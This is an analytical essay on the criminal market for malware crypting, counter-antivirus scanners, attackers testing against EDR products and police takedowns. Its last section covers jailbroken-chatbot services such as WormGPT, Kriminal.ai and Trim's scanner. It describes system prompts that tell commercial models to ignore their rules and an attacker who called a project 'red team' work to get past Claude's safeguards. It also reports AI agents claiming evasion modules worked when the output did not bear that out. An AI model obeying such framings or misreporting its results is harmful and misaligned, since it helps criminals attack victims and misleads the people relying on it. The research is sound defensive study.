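Crypt4U also advertised to the public. Oleg Koshkin, a Russian living in Estonia, ran the service with an Estonian, Pavel Tsurkan, and others. Its best documented customer was Peter Levashov, who used it for Kelihos, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) that sent spam, stole passwords and distributed ransomware. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet* describes a custom system that let Levashov repackage the malware several times a day and distribute it through multiple affiliates. The system included a file-transfer service for handling large volumes, according to the department's *Citizen of Estonia Admits Operating "Crypting" Service to Conceal Kelihos Botnet*.

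Levashov paid Koshkin about $3,000 a month from May 2014 to April 2017, according to the criminal complaint cited in BleepingComputer's *US convicts Russian national behind Kelihos botnet crypting service* (2021). That comes to roughly $108,000. At Koshkin's sentencing, prosecutors presented evidence that Kelihos had infected about 200,000 computers in the last four months of the arrangement, according to Dissent's *Russian National Sentenced for Providing Crypting Service for Kelihos Botnet* (2021). Levashov's fees for those four months came to about $12,000, or about six cents per infected computer.

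The six cents covered only crypting, and Levashov also had to pay for servers and presumably his affiliates. A few years earlier, pay-per-install services had charged 10 to 18 cents for each American or British computer. If he paid his affiliates at those rates, crypting would have added between a third and three-fifths to what he paid them. For computers in the cheapest countries, which cost less than a cent each, crypting would have been by far the larger expense.

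But the fee was apparently flat, so each extra infection lowered the average cost per computer. A criminal who paid the same $12,000 and infected 2,000 computers would have spent $6 on each. Frequent repackaging therefore favoured large operations, which would explain why smaller ones bought Cryptex licences instead.

Without a large supply of new disguises, Levashov would have struggled to replace the computers Kelihos was losing. When the FBI dismantled the network in April 2017, it was known to include at least 50,000 computers (BleepingComputer gives 60,000), and it had been infecting about that many every month. If its size was roughly steady, the average computer stayed for only about a month before its owner cleaned it, replaced it or otherwise took it out of Levashov's reach. Both figures are approximate, and the network may have been growing or shrinking, but it must still have been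 losing computers quickly.

He could easily afford the fee. BleepingComputer reports that he rented out the botnet's spamming capacity for $100 to $300 a time, so 10 to 30 rentals would have paid for a month of crypting.

Spanish police arrested Levashov in April 2017, and American authorities arrested Koshkin in California more than two years later. In June 2021, a jury convicted Koshkin of conspiracy and of aiding and abetting computer fraud, and Tsurkan pleaded guilty the next day. Koshkin was sentenced to 48 months, compared with Bondars's 14 years for running Scan4You.

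### Packing services since 2024

Security companies now often call a crypting service a packer-as-a-service. One of the best documented is HeartCrypt, which opened in February 2024 after about seven months of development and charged $20 a file. In *Crypted Hearts*, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, counted more than 2,000 malicious programs from about 45 malware families that criminals had disguised with HeartCrypt in eight months. At $20 each, they would have brought in about $40,000, or $5,000 a month. That is less than twice what Levashov alone had paid Crypt4U, though Unit 42 could count only the files it found.

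HeartCrypt's popularity also helped defenders, because analyzing one service exposed the malware of dozens of unrelated groups. Unit 42 identified patterns that HeartCrypt's disguised files had in common and used them to find thousands of samples, some from before the service opened. After some tedious early work, it automated the unpacking and recovered the hidden malware from every sample that contained any.

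HeartCrypt stayed in business after the exposure. In September 2025, nine months after Unit 42 published its findings, *HeartCrypt's wholesale impersonation effort*, from the security company Sophos, described it as still causing trouble worldwide. Sophos had seen thousands of samples and nearly 1,000 control servers. Investigators had at one point suspected a single group because the attacks used the same disguise, but the differences in malware, targets and methods suggested many separate customers.

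HeartCrypt's developers also learned from defenders. In early April 2024, a security company described how another piece of malware recognised Microsoft Defender's emulation engine. HeartCrypt was using the same trick 15 days later.

By December 2025 a newer service, Shanya, had taken over some of HeartCrypt's ransomware business. Its advertisements, which first appeared near the end of 2024, promised each customer a "(relatively)" unique stub. Sophos' *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks* found that Shanya was used to disguise a program that tries to shut down a computer's security software. Attackers used that program in a Medusa ransomware attack in April 2025 and later in attacks with three other kinds of ransomware, most often Akira. The program's targets include endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do on a computer and reports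 it to a central console. Repackaging does not change what malware does once it runs, so attackers who expect EDR have good reason to switch it off.

In Recorded Future's survey, single jobs cost from $30 to $1,000 and monthly subscriptions start at $39. One service, on sale since 2011, charges $500 a week and claims to re-encrypt each customer's file every ten minutes. Another charges $3,000 a month, the same as Levashov paid, and takes $1,000 off for customers who also rent its remote-access trojan.

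There may be fewer than 24 independent businesses. Two sellers list the same prices, from $1,000 for a single job to $20,000 for the top package, and both have been active for about six years, so they may be one business under two names. Another entry, a crypter who worked for the ransomware group Conti, was active only until 2023.

Recorded Future's estimates of sellers' earnings are also hard to interpret. It estimates that the $500-a-week service took in about $83,000 over 15 years, but a single customer paying every week would have spent that much in a little over three years. Either the business is tiny or, more probably, the estimate misses most of its payments. Recorded Future estimates that the seller of the $3,000 service, who was active for only five years, earned $3.6 million.

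Buyers have some protection against bad service, because the forums where sellers advertise also arbitrate disputes. One customer paid $6,119 for a month of a crypter and a trojan, complained that it took three weeks to get access, and eventually recovered half the money. Recorded Future argues that incompetent sellers do not last long in this market, so all 24 sellers are probably capable. That may overrate the newest sellers, who have not been in the market long enough to fail.

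Prosecutors called Koshkin's service essential to some of the world's most destructive cybercriminals, but Recorded Future's survey describes crypting as common though "by no means ubiquitous". Some large groups have their own specialists, as Conti did, and many services cannot handle unusual file types. Recorded Future adds that prices are sometimes prohibitive, which seems true of the private packages but not of a $30 job.

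### The AVCheck seizures

AVCheck was a counter-antivirus service that let customers scan files with 26 antivirus engines and check domains and internet addresses against 22 engines and blocklists. It operated from avcheck.net. (The site that Krebs described in 2009 was av-check.com, and the police announcement mentions no connection between them.)

AVCheck's results also served as advertising. In June 2023, the crypting service that now charges $500 a week announced a new version by showing its effect on a well-known trojan. Before crypting, 18 of 25 engines on AVCheck detected the file, and afterwards none did. On another scanner, the count fell from 11 of 21 to 1. Buyers could not easily check such a claim without paying, so a familiar scanner's result served in place of a guarantee.

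A clean AVCheck result was a weak guarantee. The security company eSentire studied PureCrypter, a crypter that cost $159 for three months and that its seller advertised as fully undetectable based on AVCheck results. The Hacker News (2025) reported that several products on VirusTotal detected its output. Different engines or the time between the two tests may explain the discrepancy, but either way the buyer would have received less than the advertisement promised.

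On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains and a server. One domain belonged to AVCheck, and the other three, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru, offered crypting. The Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, describe the crypting services as related to AVCheck and report that they had gathered evidence on the administrators and users over several years. Tech Monitor reports that investigators found links between AVCheck's administrators and the crypting sites. If the same people ran both, their business was a larger version of the one Esteves had run from Colchester ten years earlier.

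Before the seizure, investigators made undercover purchases from the sites to confirm that they were designed for crime, according to CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025). These purchases addressed a weakness in the Scan4You case, where prosecutors had to infer the operators' intentions largely from their messages and advertisements. An undercover buyer can record what a service offers and how its staff respond to an obviously criminal customer, although the authorities have not described these purchases in detail.

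Police also replaced AVCheck's login page with a fake one that warned users about the legal risks. Tech Monitor reports that they did this before the takedown, so some customers presumably saw the warning while they still thought the service was running normally. Anyone who saw it knew that the police controlled the site and had to assume that the police might have customers' details too.

SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* reports that the authorities seized AVCheck's database, including email addresses and other data that linked the service's use to known ransomware groups. According to prosecutors, some of those groups had attacked victims in Houston. These links help identify AVCheck's customers, but they don't show how much the service contributed to any particular attack.

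Pandagle (2025) reports in *Operation Endgame* that police gained access by exploiting the administrators' mistakes. It is unclear whether these mistakes resembled the reputation checks that exposed Scan4You. Antivirus companies were again involved, through Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership against ransomware.

The seizures were part of Operation Endgame, which began in 2024 and which the Netherlands Police call the largest collaboration ever between police and private companies against cybercrime. In the week or so before, authorities had also acted against Lumma Stealer, which stole passwords from infected computers, and DanaBot, a malware service that criminals could rent. Acting against a testing service and the malware it tested in the same campaign was probably more disruptive than acting against either alone, but it also makes the effect of the AVCheck seizure harder to isolate.

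### Arrest, successors and lasting effect

On 11 January 2026, Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. The date is inferred from SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*, which reports a Sunday evening arrest, and Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026), dated Friday 16 January, which places it on the previous weekend. The suspect had removed himself from the Dutch population register around the time of the takedown and gone to the United Arab Emirates.

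Data from the seized server led investigators to the suspect and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped him run the service, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame*. Police also took his phones and computers. The authorities did not name him, and the allegations against him were still unproven. In the Scan4You case, police caught both operators before the service went offline. Here they seized the server first, and the suspect remained free for more than seven months, but the seizure gave them the evidence that identified him.

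Criminals moved from AVCheck to five other scanning sites, according to eSentire, whose finding The Hacker News cited in an update to its report. At least one of the five was already operating before the seizure, since the crypting advertisement of June 2023 had quoted its results beside AVCheck's. By May 2026 another, KleenScan, had become the scanner that crypting sellers used most often to support their claims. In April 2026 one seller's advertisement linked to a KleenScan test of how security products reacted while the malware was running. The seller named CrowdStrike's product as the main one the malware had failed to evade.

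This looks different from 2017, when Trend Micro saw no rise in domain checks at Scan4You's main rival. But the evidence is not directly comparable, because eSentire and Recorded Future observed which scanners criminals named and used, not how many queries each scanner sent. Sellers who need scan results for their advertisements are the least able to stop using public scanners and the easiest to observe. Some of AVCheck's other customers may have given up or started testing in private, but nobody has published figures on how many.

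The supply of crypting recovered quickly, if it ever fell. At least seven of the 24 sellers in Recorded Future's survey started after the AVCheck seizures, the first on 8 June 2025, less than two weeks later. The survey covers mainly sellers who were recently active, so it cannot show how many others the police scared off. New sellers were also probably appearing at a similar rate before the seizures. There is no clear sign that buyers now pay more. HeartCrypt charged $20 a file in 2024, and several sellers offered a single job for $30 in 2026, but these are different services and the difference in price may have nothing to do with the police.

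The seized database may matter more than the closure, because police still have customers' email addresses even if those customers quickly switch to another scanner. The announcements in May 2025 reported links to ransomware groups but no charges against individual customers. Investigators did not arrest the man they believe ran the service until January 2026, so any cases against its users could take considerably longer.

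## Security products that report tests to their makers

Customers of Scan4You and AVCheck paid for a prediction of how antivirus products would treat a file on a victim's computer. While police pursued the sellers, antivirus makers changed their products in ways that made this prediction less reliable. They moved some of the checks to their own servers, treated rare files with more suspicion, looked more closely at what programs did, and began collecting records of activity on customers' computers in one place. An attacker who wanted a realistic test now had to let the product communicate with its maker, and some attackers exposed themselves by doing so.

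### What an offline copy leaves out

*CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a product that decides everything locally as an "oracle" that malware authors can test against. In response, the researchers, who worked at Google, built the CAMP system into the Chrome browser. When someone downloaded a program, Chrome first checked lists of known malicious sites and trusted publishers on the user's computer, which settled about 70% of cases. For the rest, it ran a reputation check much like Defender's, taking into account the site the download came from, and Google's servers classified the file as benign, malicious or unknown.

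A tester with a disconnected browser would get only the local part of this verdict. A connected browser would return all of it, but the verdict also depended on where the file came from. A program could pass when downloaded from the tester's server and fail when downloaded from the site that later distributed it. Testing could also change the result, since Google used the requests it received to update its data, usually within minutes.

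Between February and July 2012, CAMP served 200 million users and identified about 5 million malicious downloads a month that Google's existing blocklist had missed. Rajab and colleagues report an accuracy of almost 99%, but they measured it against another Google system, which they had tuned to avoid false alarms even though it would then miss some malware. The figure therefore partly measures how well the two systems agreed.

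Antivirus makers moved signatures to their servers as well. Trend Micro keeps most of its malware patterns there, according to its product documentation. Someone who ran such a product offline, as malware authors did with pirated copies in 2008, would be testing against fewer than half of its patterns.

Symantec focused on how rare a file was, and released its first product with reputation checks in September 2009 (Nachenberg and Seshadri, *An analysis of real-world effectiveness of reputation-based security*). By then malware authors had largely stopped sending a few files to millions of people and were sending each victim a different one. Slides by Seshadri, Ramzan and Nachenberg (2009) show that the average variant of Vundo, a family of trojans, reached just 18 Symantec users. *Reputation-based Security* (Ramzan, Seshadri and Nachenberg) reports that over 75% of the malware caught by reputation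 was on fewer than 50 users' machines. If malware is usually rare, a rare file deserves some suspicion for that reason alone. Google's researchers similarly found that in most cases a verdict of "unknown" was itself a good predictor of malware.

Reputation services made crypting less useful. A new stub removes the old signature, but it also produces a file that nobody has seen before. Zlob's downloader, which changed with every request, would have looked new to a reputation service every time. An offline scanner cannot reveal this problem because it has no data on how common a file is on other people's computers. A freshly crypted file could pass all 26 of AVCheck's engines and still trigger a warning on the first victim's computer.

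But plenty of legitimate software is rare too. Trend Micro tried to classify 1,791,803 downloaded files and, two years after they first appeared, could label fewer than 17% of them as good or bad. Most of the others had turned up on only one or a few machines. A product that blocked every unfamiliar file would presumably be unusable, so Chrome told users that a file was not commonly downloaded and offered to delete it. When the file is malicious, that leaves the decision to a user whom a criminal has already persuaded to download it.

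Rules about behaviour are easier to test offline, provided the tester runs the malware instead of only scanning it. EDR is harder to test because the agent, the software on each computer, sends much of its output to a central console, where the customer's or the vendor's analysts can examine it. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) measures detection and visibility, while the laboratory covers prevention in another test. A product can fail to stop a program and still give analysts a clear record of it. Someone at the test computer can see that the malware ran, but not whether it raised an alert or how soon an analyst would have acted on it.

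### An extortion actor's test machines

In 2024, Unit 42 published the best-known example of a test that went wrong for the tester. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) gives a fuller account. An organisation facing extortion had called in Unit 42, which is part of Palo Alto Networks, the maker of the EDR product Cortex XDR. The attacker had bought access to the organisation's network from a broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the way in.

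During the investigation, Unit 42 found that two computers connected to the organisation's Cortex system belonged to the attacker, who was using them to test a tool for bypassing Cortex XDR. They ran old versions of the product, and the attacker apparently did not realise that the agents were still connected to the victim's system. Neither account explains how they came to be connected. The attacker may have used an installer copied from the victim's network that carried the customer's registration details.

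The connection worked in both directions, so investigators could retrieve files and browser history from the attacker's side. They found several copies of the bypass tool, videos of it being used against various products, a small Kazakhstan company's expense form for the hire of 30 Mercedes cars, details of an escrow payment, and a long list of computer addresses with passwords.

The videos matched those that a forum user called KernelMode was using to sell subscriptions to a bypass tool. One video showed the name of the computer it was recorded on, which matched one of the two test machines. Others showed part of a person's name in the taskbar. An employee of the Kazakh company had the same name, and the employee's photograph on the company's website matched the one on a LinkedIn profile.

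Thomas and colleagues have moderate confidence that this employee is at least one of the people behind KernelMode, and think the employee probably helped develop the tool. They could not establish that the employee owned the test machine or carried out the extortion, because several people may have shared the machine and only the testing connected it to the attack. The investigation was therefore more successful at identifying a supplier than at identifying the extortionist.

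It's also unclear how much the exposure helped this victim. The bypass failed, according to Unit 42, and nobody tried to deploy ransomware, possibly because the attacker had lost access by then. But the attacker had already moved through the network and copied data out of it. Unit 42 found the test machines while investigating the attack, too late to warn that organisation. The exposure mainly benefited other customers, whom Palo Alto Networks could protect against the tools it found.

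### Other attackers who connected

In a case that Sophos published in June 2026, an unfamiliar computer registered in a customer's Sophos account and set off alerts about files in a folder named "test". It was a test machine, and Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the laboratory it belonged to. One virtual machine ran Sophos's agent, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR, for comparison.

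The attacker used AI agents, including one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to write code and organise the work, while people reviewed the results. Sophos thinks the attacker called the project a "red team" framework, meaning one for authorised security testing, to get round Claude's safeguards. The project produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 evasion techniques. Most failed at first, but after several rounds of revision the agents reported that almost all worked. Sophos found that the laboratory's output did not necessarily support this. If the agents were wrong, the attacker had automated the cycle of testing and revision without getting reliable results.

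Sophos linked the laboratory to ransomware and data theft. It did not name the group, but its director of threat intelligence said after the discovery that the group was still attacking organisations around the world (Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026)).

An attacker can also reveal a lot to a security company just by installing its product. In 2025, an attacker looking for Bitdefender's security software clicked on an advertisement for Huntress, a rival, and installed a free trial of its EDR product. Malware on the machine set off alerts, and Huntress's analysts recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents. They removed the agent 84 minutes after it was installed. By then they had about three months of browser history, which showed the attacker researching banks and software companies, translating messages and learning to automate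 the work. Huntress used what it found to trace 20 more compromised accounts.

This attacker may have been seeking protection rather than testing anything. They had also bought a subscription to Malwarebytes, another security product. Huntress at first suggested that the attacker had removed the agent, but corrected its account two days later.

The case made some security professionals uneasy. SC Media's *Huntress faces backlash over attacker tracking* reports that the head of another security company questioned whether private firms should be allowed to do this kind of monitoring. Techzine describes concern about how closely a vendor can watch anyone who installs its software, malicious or not. Huntress replied that EDR has to monitor a computer to protect it, and that its analysts looked more closely only because of the malware alerts. That is a reasonable defence of this investigation,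 but honest customers still have to trust the vendor with the same access, much as users of hosted AI models have to trust a provider that can read their requests.

Sophos had gone much further in 2020, when attackers in China were exploiting flaws in its firewalls. After an attack that April, it combined reports from its devices with trial-licence registrations and web analytics, and found firewalls that someone was apparently using to develop attacks (Sophos, 2024). One of them, in Chengdu, had suspicious activity going back to February. Sophos then wrote a hidden monitoring program and, after consulting lawyers, installed it on devices it was confident the attackers controlled.

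In late July the program revealed an exploit that Sophos had never seen. Sophos reproduced it and sent out a patch within three days, mixed in with fixes for minor flaws because it knew the attackers were reading its support pages. The attackers had already used the exploit against a law firm and an IT company, but the patch probably prevented a much larger attack.

### Malware authors in public sandboxes

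Sophos was watching devices it already suspected, but Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, looked for malware tests without knowing who the testers were. They used submissions from 2006 to 2013 to Anubis, a public sandbox that ran programs in isolation and reported what they did. Anyone could submit a file, so malware authors could use Anubis to test unfinished work.

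The researchers began with 32.3 million submissions. Removing bulk uploads from companies and researchers left 6.7 million, and removing files that had also appeared in those uploads left about 523,000. They then excluded files that Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen, files that would not run, and packed files. That left 121,856, submitted from 68,250 internet addresses.

The researchers looked for successive versions of the same program, because a single new file is not good evidence of malware development. They grouped files with similar contents submitted within a week of one another, which produced 5,972 groups. An expert sorted 157 of these by hand according to whether they showed malware development. The researchers used the sorted groups to train a classifier on features such as the time between creating a file and submitting it, and the amount of code that changed between versions.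 In cross-validation, the classifier found 97.4% of the development groups and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others.

One group contained three versions of a program created and submitted within about 15 minutes. The first ran until the sandbox's time limit. The author then added a check for the sandbox, and the second version shut itself down after five seconds. The third only fine-tuned the check.

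The classifier flagged 3,038 groups. Antivirus products later recognised malware in 1,474 of them, or 48%. Many of the remaining groups contained probes, small programs for collecting information about the sandbox. Symantec's antivirus detected 228 of the submitted files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after their submission to Anubis. Some reached more than 1,000 computers.

Those 135 days may overstate the warning that defenders could have had, because Symantec's date is when its antivirus detected the file on a customer's machine, and the file may have been spreading unnoticed before that. The study also found that malware from well-known espionage campaigns had been in Anubis for months or years before anyone exposed the campaigns. Graziano, writing later for Cisco, cautioned that security companies had usually detected such files within hours but had not connected them with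 the right campaign.

Still, the flagged groups were few enough for somebody to check. Spread evenly over six years, 3,038 groups would be about 1.4 a day, and Graziano and colleagues estimate that a working system would produce two or three alerts daily. The groups went unchecked because nobody was looking for these patterns at the time.

The study probably missed many commercial malware authors. Its last filter removed 62,692 packed files because the researchers could not have checked the results without reading the programs' code. That would exclude much of what the customers of crypting services submitted. Graziano and colleagues also expected malware authors to switch to private checkers once they knew researchers were watching. Private scanners had already been available for years, so the malware authors still using Anubis were probably among the less careful.

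### Paying for access to the real product

A criminal needs a working copy of an EDR product to test against it properly, and vendors try not to sell to criminals, as Lawfare notes. *Top Tier Target*, published in April 2025 by SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes how criminals get access anyway. Some buy or rent access to SentinelOne's agents and consoles on criminal forums, and part of this trade has moved to Telegram, where bots handle it. Others find customers' passwords in data stolen by malware, or bribe employees.

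According to SentinelOne, the ransomware group Nitrogen buys official licences by impersonating real companies, using lookalike domains and email addresses, and approaching small resellers that do little to check their customers. This avoids the criminal market and may cost less. It also makes a security company's defences depend partly on how carefully a small reseller checks its orders.

An attacker can use an agent to find out what the product blocks and a console to see what it reports. A victim's console is even more valuable, because the attacker can use it to turn off the victim's protection. Leaked messages from another ransomware group, Black Basta, show that its members tested against SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before attacks.

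There are now services for attackers who want only to test their malware. SentinelOne quotes the name "EDR Testing-as-a-Service" and describes semi-private environments where customers can refine malware against several products without being exposed. This is close to what Scan4You sold, and the operators face the same choice between secrecy and a realistic test. SentinelOne does not explain whether or how they deal with it.

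It doesn't give their prices either, so it's hard to say how much more a realistic test costs now. Some groups have offered employees more than $20,000 for inside help, which would have paid for over 55 years of Scan4You's $30 monthly plan. But an insider can provide much more than a test, and the offers were not specifically for access to EDR.

SentinelOne looks for unusual console logins and installations, and revokes access when it finds a leak. The attacker may still have the agent but can no longer use the wider platform, so they are more or less back to testing an offline copy.

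### Disabling the product

Other attackers try to shut the product down instead of hiding from it. On the extortion actor's test machine, Unit 42 found folders that seemed to be named after criminal associates. One name matched a forum user, Marti71, who had asked for ready-made software to "kill" antivirus products, with "regular support/subscription". KernelMode was selling subscriptions, and Marti71 later seemed pleased with the product. Like customers of crypting services, these buyers were paying for upkeep.

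A tool that disables security software is easier to test than one that disguises malware, because the attacker can see whether the software is still working. In each of KernelMode's videos, the seller ran the tool and then successfully ran a well-known program for stealing passwords. This was more convincing than a clean scan because the malware actually ran. But the videos did not show whether the security software had sent a warning before it stopped working. If the software suddenly stops reporting, that can also be a warning, provided that someone notices in time.

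The disabling program has to get past the security product before turning it off, so ransomware groups used Shanya to disguise theirs. Disabling therefore creates some new demand for crypting, but it also reduces the need to disguise whatever runs afterwards. Vendors have responded with tamper protection, which tries to stop other programs from interfering with the product. Unit 42 advises customers to check that it is switched on, so presumably some have left it off.

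In the first attack on Sophos's firewalls, in April 2020, the attackers tried to stop devices from accepting emergency fixes. Sophos responded by collecting more data from the firewalls, and by February 2021 the attackers were interfering with that data collection to hide their activity.

### Testers who stay hidden

Anyone willing to accept a less realistic test can still disconnect the product. There may also be ways to keep an agent running without its maker's knowledge. One of KernelMode's videos showed an agent registered to an unfamiliar management address, which Unit 42 traced to a fake installation token shared by a Telegram user. Unit 42 could not confirm that the token still worked. The machine in the video had the same name as the one that later gave investigators access, so someone who had tried to avoid reporting to one vendor had apparently still ended up reporting to another.

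Old versions also let attackers avoid some of the newer defences. A successful test against an old Cortex agent might not show whether the attack works on the current one, but the attack would be useful against any customer who had not updated. In February 2021, the firewall attackers returned to a flaw that Sophos had patched the previous June and used it against devices that were unpatched or too old to receive fixes.

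Unit 42, Sophos and Huntress found their testers because the testers had connected to a real customer's system or signed up for a trial themselves. All three companies sell the products that detected the testers, so they have good reason to publish their successes, and none can say how many attackers tested unnoticed. Nitrogen and the buyers on the forums SentinelOne lists are perhaps better evidence that the defences had some effect, because they spend effort and money on access to working products when they could test offline copies for almost nothing.

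## Criminal chatbots built on jailbroken commercial models

A criminal who wants a commercial AI model to help with something it refuses to do can look for a jailbreak or pay someone who has one. Sellers began offering chatbots for criminals in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Many of these chatbots turned out to be jailbreak-as-a-service, in which the seller adds a jailbreak to the customer's requests, passes them to a commercial model, and is supposed to find a new jailbreak when the developer blocks the old one.

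### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT, which went on sale in the spring or summer of 2023, was the first criminal chatbot to become well known. It ran on a model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Its developer therefore had no commercial safeguards to get past. Krebs soon identified the developer, who closed the service that August. Unit 42 reports that the developer blamed the bad publicity.

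Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro report on the market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe several Telegram channels and chatbots that use it. They also found a website's claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new WormGPT model, but they treat the figure with suspicion.

The security company Cato Networks examined two of the later versions, both sold on BreachForums. One, from October 2024, used Mixtral, a downloadable model from Mistral. The other, from February 2025, used Grok, which runs on xAI's servers. Both used a system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, to make the model ignore its rules. The Record reports that sellers of such tools typically charged €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and that some offered a private installation for €5,000.

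A seller who switches from a downloadable model to a commercial one usually gets better answers but then depends on the developer for access. If xAI recognises the seller's system prompt, it can cancel the API key, the code that identifies a paying account. Mistral cannot cut off someone running Mixtral on their own computer.

### The first systematic measurement

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms connected with language models and collected 13,353 listings, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They used GPT-4 for a first sort and checked its choices by hand. Only 25 listings advertised malicious AI services, for a total of 14 services.

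The researchers also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate sites where people can set up chatbots on other companies' models. They found 198 chatbots that would write malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites, 14 times the number of services for sale. On FlowGPT, these chatbots had been used an average of about 10,600 times each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. Some of that use may have been unrelated to hacking, since people also use jailbroken chatbots to get sexual or violent material.

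Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples. Three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took the researchers' money and delivered nothing, so at least three of the ten paid orders were a complete loss. Another seller became suspicious and refused the sale.

For some services, the source code or network traffic revealed which model was answering. For others, the researchers trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models. They identified the models behind seven services, six of which used OpenAI models. Three of those six used older OpenAI models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. The two remaining products were just jailbreak prompts, which cost 10 Hack Forums tokens, the forum's currency. On Poe and FlowGPT, 174 of the 198 chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

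Prices for these chatbots ran from about $5 for a single purchase to $199 a month. Lin and colleagues contrast this with a worm on sale for $399, but the worm was a finished product, while customers who bought chatbots still had to use them to produce working malware.

The researchers gave each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. The share of requests for code that produced something that would compile ranged from 5% to 67% across the services. Paying more did not help, as BadGPT, at $120 a month, had a rate of 22%, while Evil-GPT, which cost $10, had a rate of 57%. VirusTotal's scanners did not flag most of the code that compiled. Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the unflagged samples and judged 26 to be malicious.

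Harder tasks went worse. The services wrote 50 programs that were meant to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software. Of these, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it. The phishing emails were not impressive either. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed. (They also suspected more than a third of the legitimate emails, so they were unusually alert.)

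WormGPT probably took in about $6,000 a month between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Lin and colleagues estimate a total of $28,325 for that period, or almost $16,000 a month, which would be slightly more than Trend Micro thought Scan4You could have earned in 2013. The $28,325 looks too high because the payments they list come to 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which were worth about $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's exchange rates. They also counted 84 payments, and 84 monthly subscriptions at WormGPT's price of €109 would have cost about $10,000. Some of the income came from people who, like the researchers, paid but never got access.

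By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Two had lost their websites, and the other three had depended on older models that OpenAI retired that January. This routine retirement closed more of the services than any deliberate action the researchers recorded. Crypting services don't depend on antivirus makers in this way. Of the 25 listings, 24 were still online, so some sellers were advertising products that no longer existed.

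### Fewer brands and better models

The models that needed no jailbreak are no longer available, and newer ones take more effort to jailbreak. In earlier years, Ciancaglini and Sancho saw a new criminal chatbot brand every week. In 2025 they saw fewer, and found that a handful of established sellers had lasted, most of which offered jailbreak-as-a-service. They found no sellers who had built a competitive model and ran it on their own equipment, which is unsurprising given the cost of training one.

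Sellers often deny that their chatbots run on jailbroken commercial models. Xanthorox, which charged $300 a month, advertised an uncensored model running on its own computers. Ciancaglini and Sancho found evidence that it instead used mainstream models from companies such as Google and hid where it was sending the requests. Xanthorox also sold a coding agent that customers could run on their own machines.

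Xanthorox's customers had a free alternative in KawaiiGPT, which anyone could download from GitHub. Like Xanthorox, it passed requests to commercial models, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and it offered much the same functions. Someone who could install it had little reason to pay $300 a month for Xanthorox unless Xanthorox's jailbreaks were better or its support saved them a good deal of trouble.

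### Kriminal.ai

Kriminal.ai sells to criminals on the open web, where Google indexes it. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) lists a free version and four paid plans. The cheapest paid plan costs $12.99 a month for about 200 messages and the most expensive costs $99 for about 1,800, or 5 to 6.5 cents a message if the customer uses them all. The better plans add live search, a mode for writing code, and characters that specialise in tasks such as identity fraud. Kriminal also sells individual jobs, including a dossier on a person for 55 to 90 cents and a trace of a cryptocurrency payment for 12 cents.

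*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, concludes that the Kriminal chatbot is a jailbroken Grok, though its seller claims it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The code on Kriminal's website lists Grok as the main engine for its chats and agents. When ThreatDown's researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4. It also revealed instructions, added to every request, telling the model to ignore its safety policies.

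ThreatDown gives weight to the agreement between the code and the chatbot's answer. The code is the better evidence, because language models sometimes misidentify themselves. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for work on long documents, but the chatbot did not confirm that Claude was used. Nor does the code show how Kriminal got access to it.

Kriminal's dashboard shows more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, but even if accurate, they are small. They average about eight messages per user, and ten customers on the top plan could send almost as many messages in total in a month. ThreatDown describes Kriminal as one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market. If so, the market is either very small or spread thinly across many services.

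When a customer orders a dossier from Kriminal, the request also goes to xAI, whether the customer knows it or not. Trend Micro could similarly see from Scan4You's reputation checks which domains Scan4You's customers were about to use. xAI would have to recognise which of its accounts belonged to Kriminal before it could use this information. Its usage policy bans jailbreaking and reselling Grok's output, but SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that neither xAI nor Anthropic had said whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

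### Trim's scanner

Some sellers build the jailbroken model into a larger tool. On 31 March 2026, a member of a Russian-language forum who used the name Trim posted six ways to get round Claude Opus's safeguards. Another member replied that the methods worked. By 21 June, Trim was advertising AI Pentest Checker, a tool that looks for security flaws in websites (Mascellino, 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*).

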